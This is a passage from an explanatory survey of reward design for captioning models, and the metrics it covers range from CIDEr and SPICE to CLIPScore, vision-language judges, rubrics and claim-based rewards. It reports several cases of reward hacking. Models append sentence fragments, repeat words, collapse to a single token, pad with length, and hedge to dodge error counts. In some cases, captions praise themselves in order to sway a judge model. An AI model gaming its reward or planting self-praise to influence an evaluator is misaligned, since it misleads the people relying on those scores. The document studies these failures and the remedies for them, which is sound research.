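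Suppose the reward is SPICE and the model's greedy caption for the dog on the beach is "a dog outside", which scores 0.25. If the sampled caption is "a dog leaps for a red frisbee by the sea", it scores 0.46, which is 0.21 higher, so all its words become more probable. But if the sample is "a brown cat catches a red frisbee on the beach", it scores 0.43, and training would reinforce "cat" almost as strongly as "leaps" in the first sample. Training rewards every word according to the whole caption's score, including a false noun or a phrase the model has already used.

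Rennie and colleagues tested the method on COCO, a collection of over 100,000 photographs with about five human captions each. On its official test, they raised the best CIDEr score from 104.9 to 114.7. They also trained a small model on each of four metrics in turn and scored each version on all four. With ordinary training, the model scored 90.9 on CIDEr, 28.6 on BLEU, 52.3 on ROUGE and 24.1 on METEOR. The table shows how many points training on each metric added or subtracted.

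| Reward | Change in CIDEr | Change in BLEU | Change in ROUGE | Change in METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

On each metric, the model trained on that metric scored highest. Training on METEOR raised METEOR by 1.8 points but lowered the other three scores, while training on CIDEr raised all four, so Rennie and colleagues concentrated on CIDEr. However, all four metrics compare a caption's words with the same references, so a gain on all of them could mean better captions or just closer imitation of the references' phrasing. Rennie and colleagues reported no human ratings that could distinguish these possibilities.

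### Early signs of gaming

Vedantam and colleagues had expected developers to optimise CIDEr and to get high-scoring captions that people dislike. They therefore proposed a modified version, CIDEr-D, with three guards:

- It no longer treats different forms of a word as the same, so a caption has to use the right form.
- It lowers the score of a caption that is longer or shorter than the reference. A difference of d words multiplies the score by e^(−d²/72), which is 0.61 for six words and 0.14 for twelve.
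- It gives credit for a phrase only as many times as the reference contains it. Otherwise a model could reach the right length by repeating words that were likely to match.

CIDEr-D's rankings had a correlation of 0.94 with the original CIDEr's, so a test on ordinary captions would barely have distinguished the metric with guards against gaming from the one without them. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) adopted CIDEr-D for the official COCO test, and Rennie and colleagues used it as their training reward.

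Even with these guards, Rennie and colleagues found in early training runs that sentence fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains. These words occur in many references, so adding them to the end of a caption could raise its score even though they left the sentence unfinished. Rennie and colleagues fixed this by counting the end-of-sentence marker as a word. References don't end in "with a", so a caption that ends there now contains a sequence that matches no reference, while a complete caption can match a reference's ending. They report that this solved the problem completely, but they discovered the problem only by training on the metric.

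The gap was larger for SPICE, which had seemed a promising reward because it agreed closely with human judgments in the 2015 captioning competition. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) trained a model on SPICE alone in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, it wrote long, repetitive captions. For a picture of a fire truck, the caption began "a red double decker bus on a city street" and kept mentioning a bus on a street until it reached the length limit. SPICE checks which objects, attributes and relations a caption mentions, so repeating one does not lower the score.

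Liu and colleagues argued that a good metric should give high scores to captions that people like, and that people should like the captions it scores highly. SPICE met the first condition but not the second. Validation on existing captions mainly tests the first condition.

Their remedy was SPIDEr, an equal-weight combination of SPICE and CIDEr. To test it, they had people rate captions for 492 COCO pictures and measured the share that at least two of three raters considered better than "bad". The model with ordinary training reached 38 percent. Training on a blend of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE gave a significantly higher share, and training on SPIDEr beat the blend by about four percentage points (p = 0.014), even though the blend gave better results on all the official COCO metrics. Human captions reached 87 percent.

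This study shows that training on word-overlap metrics can produce captions that people prefer. It can't show how much of SPIDEr's advantage came from SPICE, because the raters didn't see captions from a model trained on CIDEr alone. They also didn't see any from the SPICE-trained model, which Liu and colleagues had ruled out after looking at its captions.

### CIDEr-trained entries in an audio captioning challenge

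SPIDEr later became a standard metric for audio captioning, where a program describes a sound recording. *Automated Audio Captioning*, a page from the French computer science institute IRIT, describes it as the main metric for ranking such systems. But SPIDEr depends mostly on CIDEr, because CIDEr scores are much higher than SPICE scores. The entry with the highest SPIDEr in a 2023 challenge scored 0.539 on CIDEr and 0.149 on SPICE, so CIDEr supplied 78 percent of its SPIDEr score.

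DCASE is an annual contest for programs that analyse sound. Its *Automated Audio Captioning* (2023) announced that the organisers would rank entries by SPIDEr-FL, which lowers the SPIDEr score when a separate model detects fluency errors. DCASE (2024) replaced it with FENSE, which compares the caption's meaning with that of the references and penalises sentences with errors. Neither set of rules gives a reason for the change. Poor fluency in models trained on CIDEr is a plausible reason, and the fluency penalty mattered in the 2023 results.

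A team from Hanyang University submitted one entry with ordinary training and three that used reinforcement learning on CIDEr. The table compares them with the winner, using the scores DCASE published. Each entry's rank out of 29 is in brackets.

| Entry | Trained on CIDEr | SPIDEr | SPIDEr-FL | FENSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | no | 0.327 (4) | 0.327 (1) | 0.536 (2) |
| Hanyang 1 | no | 0.312 (8) | 0.308 (8) | 0.521 (7) |
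| Hanyang 2 | yes | 0.330 (3) | 0.229 (27) | 0.362 (28) |
| Hanyang 3 | yes | 0.335 (2) | 0.231 (26) | 0.363 (27) |
| Hanyang 4 | partly | 0.344 (1) | 0.315 (4) | 0.488 (17) |

The three CIDEr-trained entries would have taken the first three places under plain SPIDEr. With the fluency penalty, two of them fell almost to the bottom. Hanyang 4, which combined models from before and after reinforcement learning, dropped only to fourth.

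Hanyang 1 and 2 make the best comparison because they have the same number of parameters and list the same training data. Reinforcement learning raised Hanyang 2's SPIDEr score by 0.018, but the fluency penalty removed 31 percent of that score, compared with 1 percent for Hanyang 1. A measure of similarity in meaning, with no check for errors, barely changed (0.527 for Hanyang 1 and 0.522 for Hanyang 2). The captions seem to have kept their meaning while their grammar got worse, but no people judged them, so this conclusion relies on the error detector.

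### Five image-text metrics as rewards

CLIPScore and similar metrics don't use reference captions, so a model can't raise its score by copying the references' phrasing. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics*, tested whether models could exploit these metrics in other ways. A cobra effect occurs when an incentive worsens the problem it was meant to solve.

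Ma and colleagues gave a captioning model 15 passes of ordinary training on COCO. They then trained five copies for another 20 passes with self-critical sequence training, each on a different metric:

- CLIPScore
- BLIPScore, which uses the same formula with a newer model, BLIP, in place of CLIP
- UMIC, a network trained to tell human captions from artificially damaged ones
- InfoMetIC, which looks for wrong words and for parts of the picture that the caption leaves out
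- InfoMetIC-plus, a variant of InfoMetIC

The table shows how much each metric rose and the new captions' scores on two word-overlap metrics. Before reinforcement learning, the model's captions scored 110.5 on CIDEr and 27.4 on METEOR.

| Reward | Reward score before | Reward score after | CIDEr after | METEOR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 73.5 | 77.2 | 52.6 | 27.3 |
| BLIPScore | 45.1 | 47.0 | 68.4 | 26.9 |
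| UMIC | 66.5 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 24.8 |
| InfoMetIC | 40.3 | 46.3 | 47.5 | 26.9 |
| InfoMetIC-plus | 10.9 | 15.2 | 38.2 | 26.9 |

All five metrics rose, but CIDEr fell by 38 to 68 percent. For a picture of a dog, the original model wrote "a dog laying on a rug with a tennis ball". After training on CLIPScore, it wrote "a dog laying on a rug with a white ball", followed by "on a rug with a white ball and white ball". The BLIPScore model's caption for a green bus included "a tree and a tree tree next the street next". Ma and colleagues found problems like these in nearly all the test captions.

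The fall in CIDEr overstates the damage, because many of the new captions are much longer than the references. About half of the paper's example captions are exactly 20 words long, probably because of a length limit. COCO references have about ten words, and CIDEr-D's length penalty alone removes three quarters of the score when the lengths differ by ten words. METEOR understates the damage because it hardly changed for the CLIPScore model, so a developer who used it as an independent check would have missed the problem.

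CLIP's training probably explains why its score rewards repetition. That training did little to teach CLIP the difference between a clean caption and the same caption with "white ball" repeated, because both fit the picture better than a caption about a bus. UMIC's training included damaged captions, but the model trained on UMIC also repeated itself.

Ma and colleagues had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, rate the captions for 5,000 pictures from 0 to 1 on qualities such as coherence, relevance and fluency. The five metric-trained models had average ratings 0.137 to 0.230 lower than the original model's. No people rated the captions, but the errors are obvious enough that the choice of judge probably matters little here.

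The experiment is also limited to one fairly small captioning model with a vocabulary of 9,487 words. The paper gives results only from before and after reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether the captions improved at first, as the over-optimisation curves for chatbots would suggest.

### Repairing a metric with its own failures

The bad captions are also useful, because they show exactly what the metric overrates. Ma and colleagues used them to repair CLIPScore with a method they call Self-Improving:

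1. Train a captioning model on CLIPScore until its captions go wrong.
2. For each of the 113,287 training pictures, collect one human caption and the model's bad caption.
3. Retrain CLIP so that each picture matches its human caption better than any other text, including the bad captions.
4. Use the repaired CLIPScore as the reward for a new captioning model.

As a control, they retrained another copy of CLIP on the human captions alone. The table compares the three versions as metrics on two tests. Flaws Caption, a benchmark that Ma and colleagues built, has 5,000 pictures, each with five human captions and five flawed ones. A metric passes on a picture if it scores a human caption highest, so guessing would score 50 percent. The other test measures how well each version agrees with the human ratings in Flickr8k-Expert.

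| Version of CLIPScore | Flaws Caption (%) | Flickr8k-Expert (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2 | 53.5 |
| Retrained on human captions | 56.3 | 57.4 |
| Retrained on human and bad captions | 96.6 | 56.3 |

The original CLIPScore barely distinguishes human captions from flawed ones, and UMIC usually scores the flawed caption higher, favoring the human one only 31.3 percent of the time. The repair raises CLIPScore's accuracy to 96.6 percent. But the repaired version scores slightly lower than the control on Flickr8k-Expert because, as Ma and colleagues point out, the captions in that dataset don't contain these flaws. A developer who chose a reward by its agreement with human ratings would therefore have chosen the control. The model trained on the control described a cutting board with the word "wooden" eleven times in a row, while the model trained on the repaired metric wrote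 "a wooden cutting board with some wooden utensils".

On average, GPT-4V rated captions from the model trained on the repaired reward 5.7 points above the original model's, and captions from the model trained on the control 3.2 points below. Yet it picked the control model's caption as the best of eight more often than the original model's. Training on the control seems to have produced some very good captions and many terrible ones. The 5.7-point gain is less certain than the collapse that the repaired reward fixed, because GPT-4V was the only judge and had to compare captions that were mostly readable.

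The 96.6 percent is also weaker evidence than it looks. The paper doesn't explain where the benchmark's flawed captions came from, but there are five per picture and five metric-trained models, which suggests that each model wrote one. If so, the repaired metric had already been trained on the same kinds of error. It might not detect a new kind, and Ma and colleagues describe only one round of repair.

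### The case for rewarding CLIP similarity

Human captions in COCO mostly mention the obvious objects, so a model trained to match them tends to leave out whatever makes a picture different from similar ones. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed CLIPScore as a reward in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*. They compared five ways of training the same model. The last column shows how often CLIP, given only the caption, ranked the right picture first among the test pictures.

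| Reward | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Right picture first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CIDEr and CLIPScore | 0.772 | 124.6 | 24.4% |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

Training on CIDEr raised CIDEr scores but made the captions no easier to match to their pictures. Training on CLIPScore alone doubled the share of correct matches, to well above the 29.5 percent for human captions, but made the captions ungrammatical. One caption, for a picture of planes seen from an airport terminal, ended in "terminal window motion position area motionn". The high matching scores are weak evidence that the captions were good, because CLIP was used both to train the captioning model and to test it.

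Cho and colleagues therefore added a grammar term. They took human captions and damaged copies of them, made by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. They then trained a small network on top of CLIP's text encoder to estimate g, the probability that a caption is grammatical. The new reward was

reward = 2 × CLIPScore + g

The weights help explain why this worked. The broken captions produced without the grammar term scored about 0.10 higher on CLIPScore than captions from ordinary training, which would add 0.20 to the new reward. But a clearly broken caption can lose nearly a full point through the grammar term g, so breaking the grammar no longer raises the total reward. With the grammar term, the model described the same airport scene as "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal", while the CIDEr-trained model didn't mention the rain.

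Cho and colleagues then had ten people judge each pair of captions for 50 pictures that didn't come from COCO. Overall, annotators preferred the caption from the model trained with the CLIPScore and grammar reward in 51.0 percent of judgments and the caption from the CIDEr-trained model in 30.8 percent, with the rest ties. They also preferred the CLIPScore and grammar model's captions on background, objects, attributes and relations.

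This is good evidence that training with a CLIP-based reward can produce captions people prefer to those from training with CIDEr. The annotators never saw captions from a model trained with CLIPScore alone, so the result isn't evidence for that reward. The lead over ordinary training was much smaller than the lead over CIDEr, at 49.0 to 41.8 percent, and with only 50 pictures it could be due to chance.

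In the two comparisons, the CIDEr-trained model lost more clearly to the same opponent than the ordinarily trained model did, which hints that CIDEr training made captions less appealing. Liu and colleagues found the opposite for rewards that combined CIDEr with other metrics, but they used COCO pictures. CIDEr rewards the phrasing of COCO captions, and that phrasing may help less on other pictures.

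### What each remedy prevents

Later methods try to keep the benefits of CLIP-based rewards without the broken language. They prevent different problems, so they can fail in different ways.

| Remedy | How it works | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding CIDEr | The reward also counts overlap with references | Wording far from the references |
| Grammar term | A network learns to recognise artificially damaged captions | The kinds of damage its designers thought of |
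| Discriminator | A network learns to tell human captions from the model's, and its verdict joins the reward | Text that doesn't resemble human captions |
| DiCO | The model learns from comparisons between its own captions, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model | Large changes in how the model writes |
| Self-Improving and Self-Cap | The metric trains on bad captions that a model generated | Flaws that have already appeared |
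| PAC-S++ | CLIP trains further on cleaner captions | High scores for careless text like that found on the web |

Adding CIDEr to the reward is the safest remedy but brings the smallest gain. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, it kept the CIDEr score at 124.6 but lost most of the improvement in matching captions to pictures. A detail that no reference caption mentions doesn't raise the CIDEr score, so this remedy also discourages the specific captions that made a CLIP reward attractive.

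The grammar term and Self-Improving both train a network to recognise bad captions. Cho and colleagues simulated the errors they expected, while Ma and colleagues used captions from a model whose training had failed. The second approach requires a failed training run first, but it covers errors that nobody would have thought to simulate. A discriminator can go further if it keeps training alongside the captioning model, because its training examples then include new flaws as they appear.

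DiCO limits how far the model can move from its starting point but doesn't correct what the metric overrates. The limit protects fluency if the starting model is fluent, but a small change can still do harm if the metric rewards it. PAC-S++ improves the metric more generally. Its designers report that training on it produces less repetitive captions than training on CLIPScore, though the captions added to the metric's own training data don't target repetition directly.

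Developers can also keep the reward unchanged and stop the model from repeating words. DCASE's 2024 baseline system blocks repeats within a caption, except for common words such as "a" and "the". This removes the most visible sign of over-optimisation, but not other errors that the reward may have encouraged.

Most of these remedies do more to keep captions well written than to keep them accurate. "A brown cat catches a red frisbee on the beach" is grammatical, reads like a human caption and repeats nothing, whether or not it matches the image. In the FOIL test, CLIPScore gave the caption with the false noun the higher score in about 13 percent of pairs, so a model could raise its reward with some false nouns and still pass a fluency check. Cho and colleagues' annotators preferred the new captions to the CIDEr-trained ones on objects, by 55.2 to 32.8 percent. But they chose the better of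 two captions and didn't count errors, so a caption that mentioned more objects could have won even if one of them was wrong.

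## Models trained on the verdicts of vision-language judges

In CapArena, vision-language judges were far more accurate than CIDEr or CLIPScore at ranking models that write long captions. From 2025, several groups also used judges' ratings as rewards in training. Most of the resulting captions stayed readable, but the training also reproduced the judges' preferences, which differed from judge to judge.

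### Group-relative policy optimisation

The studies in this section all use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that developers first used for mathematical problems. Self-critical training compares one sampled caption with the model's greedy caption. In GRPO, the model instead writes several captions of the same picture, usually four to eight, and the training program compares each one's reward with the group's:

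advantage = (caption's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes captions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Clipping limits how much one update can change a caption's probability, and some developers add a KL penalty.

Suppose a judge rates four captions of the dog on the beach from 0 to 10. The leaping dog gets 8, the dog playing with a frisbee 6, the dog outside 4 and the cat 2. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the best caption has an advantage of (8 − 5) / 2.24 = 1.34.

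A strict judge does no harm here, because subtracting the average cancels anything that affects all the ratings equally. But even a small bias toward some captions in a group can have a large effect. If four captions are equally good but the judge gives 7 to three of them and 8 to the longest, the average is 7.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The longest caption then has an advantage of 1.73, more than the clearly best caption had in the first group. Once a model's captions are all about equally good, the judge's bias may account for most of the differences in their ratings, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it.

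### A taste for short captions and a taste for long ones

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open vision-language model, with three different rewards. The first was a rating from a judge called UnifiedReward, a reward model trained on many captions from text-to-image datasets. Such captions are typically short and mention only the main objects. The second was a rating from Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself, prompted to act as a judge. The third depended on whether a language model could answer questions about the picture from the caption alone.

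With UnifiedReward as the judge, the captions got shorter and shorter until the model wrote only ":description". With Qwen as the judge, they filled up with irrelevant text. One caption, for a bar chart from a survey of how many Republicans thought Donald Trump fought for their beliefs, had ten numbered sections, including one on "possible implications". It stated that younger groups had lower percentages than older ones, but gave 76 and 82 percent for the younger groups and 51 and 68 percent for the older ones. Some of this model's captions also included repeated claims that they were high quality.

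Xing and colleagues measured how informative the captions were with a test called Prism, in which a language model that can't see the picture answers benchmark questions from the caption. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across 11 benchmarks, and the percentages for two of them.

| Reward | Average | ChartQA (charts) | WeMath (maths problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.9 | 65.6 | 54.4 |
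| UnifiedReward's ratings | 38.4 | 54.9 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B's ratings | 42.5 | 71.4 | 54.3 |
| Question answering | 48.3 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

Despite the padding, training on Qwen's ratings improved the average by 2.6 points. The ratings evidently reflected quality as well as a bias towards length, and the captioning model learned from both. Prism probably overstates the quality of these captions, since a language model can skip irrelevant paragraphs that would annoy a human reader. Prism also closely resembles the question-answering reward, which gives the last row an advantage.

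The UnifiedReward model lost only 1.5 points on average, surprisingly little given that its output had collapsed to a single word by the end of training. The score probably comes from a version saved before the collapse, because the paper's example from this model is still a full paragraph. But the loss was large on charts, where the answers depend on details that a short caption leaves out. The WeMath score rose, perhaps because the questions themselves contain much of the problem.

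Training on a judge's ratings also helped on video. In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B to describe video clips. Its Prism average rose from 41.2 to 44.7 when the reward came from a Qwen3-VL judge's ratings, and to 47.5 when it came from question answering. Training on a judge can therefore make captions more informative, even if it also makes them worse in other ways.

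### Captions that praise themselves

Huang and colleagues found a worse problem when they compared RubiCap with simpler rewards. In one comparison, the reward was a score from 0 to 10 from a Qwen2.5-VL-7B judge, which was given the picture, a reference caption and the new caption. Captioning models with 3 billion and 2 billion parameters eventually stopped describing most test pictures and instead wrote something like "This image description is absolutely correct and complete", followed by an assurance that the description was clear and detailed.

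The wording is close to the judge's instructions, which were to assess whether the caption was correct, covered the important details and was well written. The judge reads the caption as part of its prompt, so a sentence about the caption's quality can probably sway the rating much as an instruction would. Word-overlap metrics can't make this mistake, because the word "correct" doesn't raise the score unless a reference contains it. The judge made it even though it had a reference caption to compare with.

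In GPT-4.1's pairwise comparisons, the 3-billion-parameter model's captions beat the starting model's only 7.8 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues report self-praise at the two smaller sizes but don't mention it for their 7-billion-parameter model, which had the same judge. Two affected models are too few to show that size was the cause. The failure is easy to spot by reading a handful of the captions.

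### Fewer mistakes by saying less

The judges in these experiments were small, so a stronger judge might have avoided the problem. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro, a large commercial model, to train a captioning model with 32 billion parameters that had already learned from two million captions written by Gemini. In two of the training runs, Gemini gave each caption an overall score from 0 to 10, with a reference caption in one run and without it in the other. Its instructions were to consider how much of the picture the caption covered, to penalise vagueness where the picture was clear and not to reward length by itself.

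Both runs quickly reached high rewards, and the captions got much shorter. They contained fewer invented details but left out more of what was in the picture, especially in the run without a reference. The table shows F1 scores on a public captioning benchmark. Like SPICE, these scores reflect both coverage and accuracy. The last two rows are for rewards that count individual errors.

| Reward | Average of nine categories | Objects | Number of objects | Camera angle |
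|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.5 | 81.2 | 44.1 | 63.8 |
| Overall score, with reference | 67.9 | 79.8 | 37.0 | 66.3 |
| Overall score, without reference | 65.8 | 74.8 | 31.1 | 67.3 |
| Claim-based, relative | 71.5 | 82.8 | 49.8 | 67.0 |
| Claim-based, own errors only | 69.3 | 79.5 | 45.6 | 65.5 |

The largest losses were in counting. A caption can avoid giving a wrong number by saying "several chairs" instead of "seven chairs". Both runs would have looked successful to a developer who tracked only invented details.

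The instructions may explain part of the result, because they also included "penalize hallucination more than omission" (a hallucination is an invented detail). Omissions are also harder for a judge to notice. In a separate check, Gemini found 0.80 omissions per caption with a human reference caption and 0.44 with only the picture. It also found fewer invented details without the reference, 0.97 per caption instead of 1.52. The two checks used different prompts, but the result fits the training runs, in which training with the judge that had no reference produced the barest captions.

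If a caption's overall score rises from 6 to 8, the caption may have become more accurate, or it may have dropped every statement that the judge could doubt. The score can't distinguish the two. *ClaimDiff-RL* compares all its models after 200 training steps because performance declined after that, even with its own rewards.

### Answering questions from the caption

The question-answering reward replaces the judge's opinion with a test of whether the caption is useful. Xing and colleagues set it up in four steps:

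1. A large vision-language model writes five multiple-choice questions about each training picture.
2. A smaller one tries every question several times with the picture and several times without it. A question stays only if the model usually gets it right with the picture and usually gets it wrong without it.
3. During training, a text-only language model answers the remaining questions from each new caption, with the options in random order.
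4. The share of correct answers is the caption's reward.

A caption that mentions a red frisbee helps answer a question about the frisbee's colour, but a statement that the caption is absolutely correct does not. A caption therefore gains nothing directly from self-praise or from a style that a judge would score highly.

When Xing and colleagues trained on questions that had failed the filter in step 2, scores were 1.1 points lower, because the language model could sometimes answer correctly whatever the caption contained. Scores also fell by 1.1 points when the language model answered only one sampled question per caption instead of four. Language models tend to favour certain answer positions, and averaging over several answers with reshuffled options evens out this bias.

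The number of questions per picture mattered little. One question raised the average score on five benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and three raised it to 48.5. The captioning model doesn't see the question before it writes, so its best strategy is to describe anything that someone might ask about.

That strategy also makes captions longer. Yang and colleagues found that captions kept growing during training until more than 30 percent were cut off at the length limit. They added a second reward for length, which is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls linearly to 0 at 3,072. Caption lengths then stabilized, and scores on video benchmarks stayed about the same. But 2,048 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words, so a short caption can still gain a few hundred words of padding without losing any of the length reward.

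Huang and colleagues noticed that the model from the original CapRL study still often ended its captions with self-praise, saying that the description "should provide a pure text model with sufficient information" to answer any questions. This remark adds no information about the picture, but it doesn't lower the reward either, so training does little to discourage it.

False details are a more serious weakness, because a caption is not penalized for a false detail that no question tests. The table compares the coverage and accuracy of captions before and after training with CapRL++. For the video tests, coverage is recall and accuracy is precision.

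| Test | Coverage before | Coverage after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT (images) | 59.3 | 73.7 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| Dream-1K (video) | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, objects (video) | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |
| CaReBench, actions (video) | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |

Coverage rose sharply on every test, while accuracy rose slightly on images and fell by 7 to 11 points on video. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the fall to correct details that are missing from the reference descriptions. That can't be the whole explanation, since they had already given Dream-1K denser references and relaxed the matching for plausible extra details. They acknowledge that longer captions also sometimes include invented details.

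For images, the evidence is mixed. *CCCaption* tested the original CapRL model on nine image collections and found that its average score for correct statements was 66.9, slightly below the starting model's 67.8. The HAT result was in the opposite direction. *CCCaption* also tracked correctness during training and found that it fell markedly in the later stages while the reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues saw the same divergence between reward and quality in chatbots, although in *CCCaption* only one aspect of quality, correctness, fell.

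### Rubrics for each picture

RubiCap gives the judge a rubric, a set of yes-or-no criteria, for each training picture. Five vision-language models from different families caption the picture, and so does the model about to be trained. Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the captions, treating a detail as correct only if at least three of the five models mention it, and writes criteria for what that model missed or got wrong. For a picture of a cake with "24 CARROT CAKE" written on it, one criterion was whether the caption mentioned those words.

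Each criterion has a weight of 1 for a minor flaw, 2 for an important gap or 3 for a critical failure. During training, a text-only language model checks the captions against the criteria, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The 3-billion-parameter RubiCap model beat the starting model in 68.6 percent of comparisons, in the same setting where training on a single rating produced self-praise and a win rate of 7.8 percent. Both the rubrics and reinforcement learning contributed to this result. When Huang and colleagues instead had the model rewrite its captions to meet the same criteria and then trained it to imitate the rewrites, the win rate was 64.0 percent.

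A rubric covers only the mistakes that the model made before training. Suppose the model's first caption for the dog on the beach was "a dog outside". The rubric might then give a weight of 3 to mentioning a frisbee, 2 to placing the scene on a beach and 1 to giving the frisbee's colour. It would not include the dog, because Gemini has instructions to leave out anything the model already gets right. "A brown cat catches a red frisbee on the beach" would earn the full reward, because it meets all three criteria and the text-only judge can't see the picture to tell that the animal is wrong. "A dog plays with a frisbee" would earn 3 / 6 = 0.5.

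Updating the rubrics during training would help but would mean paying for the large models repeatedly. Writing the rubrics once for 50,000 pictures cost about $628, and Huang and colleagues leave updates to future work. Another limitation is that a detail noticed by only one or two of the five models never becomes a criterion, however important it is.

These weaknesses don't seem to have done much damage so far. When GPT-5.4 ranked anonymous captions from several sources, the 7-billion-parameter RubiCap model received the lowest penalty for invented details, even against models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Human experts preferred RubiCap to the methods they compared it with. But training lasted only one pass through the pictures, and longer training would give the model more chances to learn errors that its rubrics don't cover.

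### Checking claim by claim

*ClaimDiff-RL* keeps the strong judge but changes its task to produce claim-based rewards. Gemini receives the picture, the new caption and a reference caption it wrote earlier. It lists the concrete differences between the two captions and checks each one against the picture, so it can find errors in the reference too. For every difference, Gemini records whether each caption contains an error and how serious it is. A matter of style is minor (weight 1), a missing detail is medium (1.25) and a false statement is major (1.6).

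Let D be the number of differences, E the total weight of the new caption's errors and F the total weight of the reference's errors. The two versions of the reward are

relative reward = 1/2 − (E − F) / (2 × 1.6 × D)

own-errors reward = 1 − E / (1.6 × D)

If Gemini finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward. Otherwise a caption too empty to compare could get full marks.

The next table applies these formulas to the captions of the dog on the beach, with "a brown dog catches a red frisbee on the beach" as the reference. The lists of differences are invented but follow the judge's instructions. The last two captions add two details that are true but missing from the reference, such as the waves and the sky.

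| Caption | D | E | F | Relative reward | Own-errors reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a dog leaps for a red frisbee by the sea | 2 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| a dog outside | 3 | 3.75 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| a brown cat catches a red frisbee on the beach | 1 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the leaping dog, with two more true details | 4 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| the brown cat, with two more true details | 3 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

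The first three captions come out in the order people would probably choose, which neither BLEU nor SPICE achieved. But adding the two details raises the cat caption's score from 0 to 0.59, because each detail counts as an omission by the reference and also increases the number of differences. The cat caption then scores almost as high as the leaping dog caption, despite naming the wrong animal. The own-errors reward ignores the reference's mistakes and keeps the two captions' scores further apart.

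The training results fit this arithmetic. The relative reward produced the longest captions, with few omissions, while the own-errors reward steadily reduced the number of invented details. This also explains why the relative reward scored higher on a benchmark that gives credit for coverage, with an average F1 of 71.5 against 69.3 for the own-errors reward.

The choice of weights for different errors shifts the balance between inventing details and omitting them. The following table shows this effect for the relative reward, measured in average errors per caption on 160 pictures with human-written references.

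| Weights (minor, medium, major) | Invented details | Omitted details |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Each step down the table removes about two invented details for every extra omission. No row has the fewest of both errors, so a developer has to decide which matters more. Someone who can't see the picture to check the caption may prefer the last row, while someone who uses captions to search a photo collection may prefer the first. When the judge gives only an overall score, its weighting of the two errors is hidden. Gemini, which supplied the reward, also produced the counts. Three human experts checked about 300 of its decisions and agreed with 87 percent of them.

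A reward based on counting errors encourages hedging, because "possibly a collie" is harder to mark as false than "a collie". Gemini's instructions already treated needless hedging as an error, but the trained model still used 1.75 hedging phrases per 100 words. *ClaimDiff-RL* therefore added a penalty that doesn't rely on the judge. A program searches the caption for phrases such as "might be", "roughly" and "hard to tell". One phrase per 90 words carries no penalty, and each extra phrase multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra phrases reduce it by 39 percent.

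The penalty cut the rate to 0.89 hedging phrases per 100 words, which in a 250-word caption is a drop from about 4.4 phrases to 2.2. The rule allows two without penalty, so the model seems to have learned to hedge about as often as it can without being penalized. Inventions fell only from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, and omissions rose from 0.76 to 0.80.

The program recognises only the phrases on its list, so a model can still be vague by calling the collie "an animal" if the judge doesn't mark it down. The penalty also applies when the picture is unclear and "possibly" is justified, whereas the judge's instructions make an exception for such cases.

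GPT-5.2 and Gemini both counted invented details in the same captions. Their counts had a rank correlation of 0.65 for the starting model's captions, but only 0.45 for those of the model trained on the relative reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* attributes the drop to the remaining errors being subtler and so harder to judge. The correlation could also have dropped because training on Gemini's verdicts removed mainly the errors that Gemini detects and left those it misses. Distinguishing between these explanations would require human counts.

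### Separate rewards for completeness and correctness

*CCCaption* keeps question answering as a reward for completeness and adds a second reward for correctness. Four vision-language models write the questions, about ten per picture, so that they cover more of it than one model's questions would. For correctness, the training program splits each caption into as many as five short statements, and a judge rates how well the picture supports each one. Most statements are true, so captions differ little in correctness, and *CCCaption* gives it 95 percent of the weight:

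reward = 0.05 × completeness + 0.95 × correctness

The table shows the results of training Qwen3-VL-2B with only one of the rewards. "Answers" is the percentage of questions a model can answer from the caption, and "Correct" is the score for statements that the picture supports. ChartQA contains charts, and OCRBench contains pictures with text to read.

| Reward | ChartQA, answers | ChartQA, correct | OCRBench, answers | OCRBench, correct |
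|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
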